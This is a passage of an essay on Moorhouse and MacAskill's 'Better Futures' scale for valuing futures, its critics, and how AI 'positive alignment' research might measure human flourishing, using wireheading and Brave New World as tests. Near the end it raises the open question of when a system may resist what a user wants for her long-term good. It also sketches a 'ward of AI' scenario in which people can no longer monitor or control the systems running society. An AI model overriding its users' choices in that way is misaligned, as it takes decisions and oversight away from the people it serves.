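Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale measures a future's distance from the best feasible one, so a low number can give a misleading impression of what life in that future would be like. If common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001, its hundred billion inhabitants are still wonderfully happy, and the possibility of a larger or stranger civilisation doesn't make their lives emptier. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such a future would be wonderful in absolute terms. Someone who doesn't feel its distance from the best feasible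 future as a loss may see no reason to call it a failure.

The number also depends on how one handles moral uncertainty. The essay gives an example with three views, one without a ceiling on value, which gives common-sense utopia 0.0001, and two with ceilings, which give it 0.8. A person who finds all three equally plausible could average them:

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53

By this calculation, common-sense utopia is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the average depends on an arbitrary assumption, that the same amount is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future on all three views. They argue that more plausible ways of comparing the views give more influence to the view without a ceiling. They also say they don't want to push strong conclusions on such a difficult question. Easygoing liberalism therefore survives better than the essay's title suggests.

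Carl Shulman raised a practical problem in the same forum discussion. If value is the product of a great many factors, people who fix one of them will still get most of the others wrong. They might raise the value of the future from 10^-10 to 10^-9, a tenfold improvement that still leaves almost all the possible value lost. Much more is at stake in worlds where society tends to get things right, because preventing one disaster there could secure nearly all of that value.

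MacAskill answered that the number of factors matters a lot. In the simple model, perfecting one factor doubles the expected value. With a hundred factors it stays practically zero, but with five it rises from 0.03 to 0.06. He added that people might improve all the factors together. Moorhouse pointed out that correlation alone would help. If all five factors always had the same value, each would still average 0.5, but the expected product would be 1/6 (about 0.17) instead of 0.03. A society whose institutions made it good or bad at everything at once would have a better chance of a great future than one that got each question right or wrong by luck.

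*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, another forum post, objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a negative number, although a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors does not fix the model, because two factors of −0.5 multiply to 0.25, which would give a future with two atrocities a positive score. Any indicator that multiplies its dimensions has the same problem. The post also argues that the series overstates how well anyone can predict the effects of acting now. This is a fair criticism of the series' practical advice, but not of its claim that a contented society could be making an enormous mistake.

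### Measuring flourishing under AI

AI developers face a version of these problems when they decide what their systems should aim for. In *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., May 2026), sixteen researchers, some at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They describe flourishing as having many dimensions that differ between cultures, and want users and communities to decide which goals a system should support.

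Existing tests mostly examine what a chatbot writes. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses 1,229 questions, some from professional licensing exams, to score answers on seven dimensions of flourishing. When a question has no single correct answer, other AI models judge the response. An assistant could do very well on this test while its users' lives got worse.

Laukkonen and colleagues would follow the users themselves over long periods. They propose to combine people's own reports with observations of how they are doing, and to track:

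- mood, loneliness and emotional satisfaction
- autonomy, mastery of skills and resilience

Because such studies are slow, early signs of progress have also been proposed. One is that users act less on impulse and more on desires they endorse on reflection. Another is that an assistant that helps with a task also teaches the user to do it alone, or at least to monitor and control the work at an expert level.

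Wireheads would fail a measure of skills, even though their mood would be excellent and they might never feel lonely. In *Brave New World*, resilience looks like the most informative measure, because the Deltas riot when a visitor throws away a single ration of soma. Reflective desires would be much less informative there, since the sleep lessons shape those too.

The other scenarios are harder to detect. In the experience machine, users would seem to have skills and close friends, so only an observer outside the tank would notice anything wrong. A ward of AI might be skilled and resilient in her own life. Researchers would detect her lack of power only if they asked whether people could monitor and control the systems that run society, and not just the assistant that helps with their homework. Studies of human users would not cover digital minds, although Laukkonen and colleagues accept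 that the welfare of such minds may eventually have to count.

In practice, developers may measure an even narrower set of outcomes. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reviewed existing assessments of how AI affects people and found that most concentrate on mental and emotional well-being. Soma and a pleasant electric current would both improve scores on those measures.

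The adult who chooses wireheading and renews her choice every month exposes a conflict within *Positive Alignment*. Her skills decline, so the AI that maintains her cap is failing her by the proposed measures. But she is also supposed to decide for herself what flourishing means, and she has chosen wireheading. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist what a user wants for the sake of her long-term good, but leave the question open.
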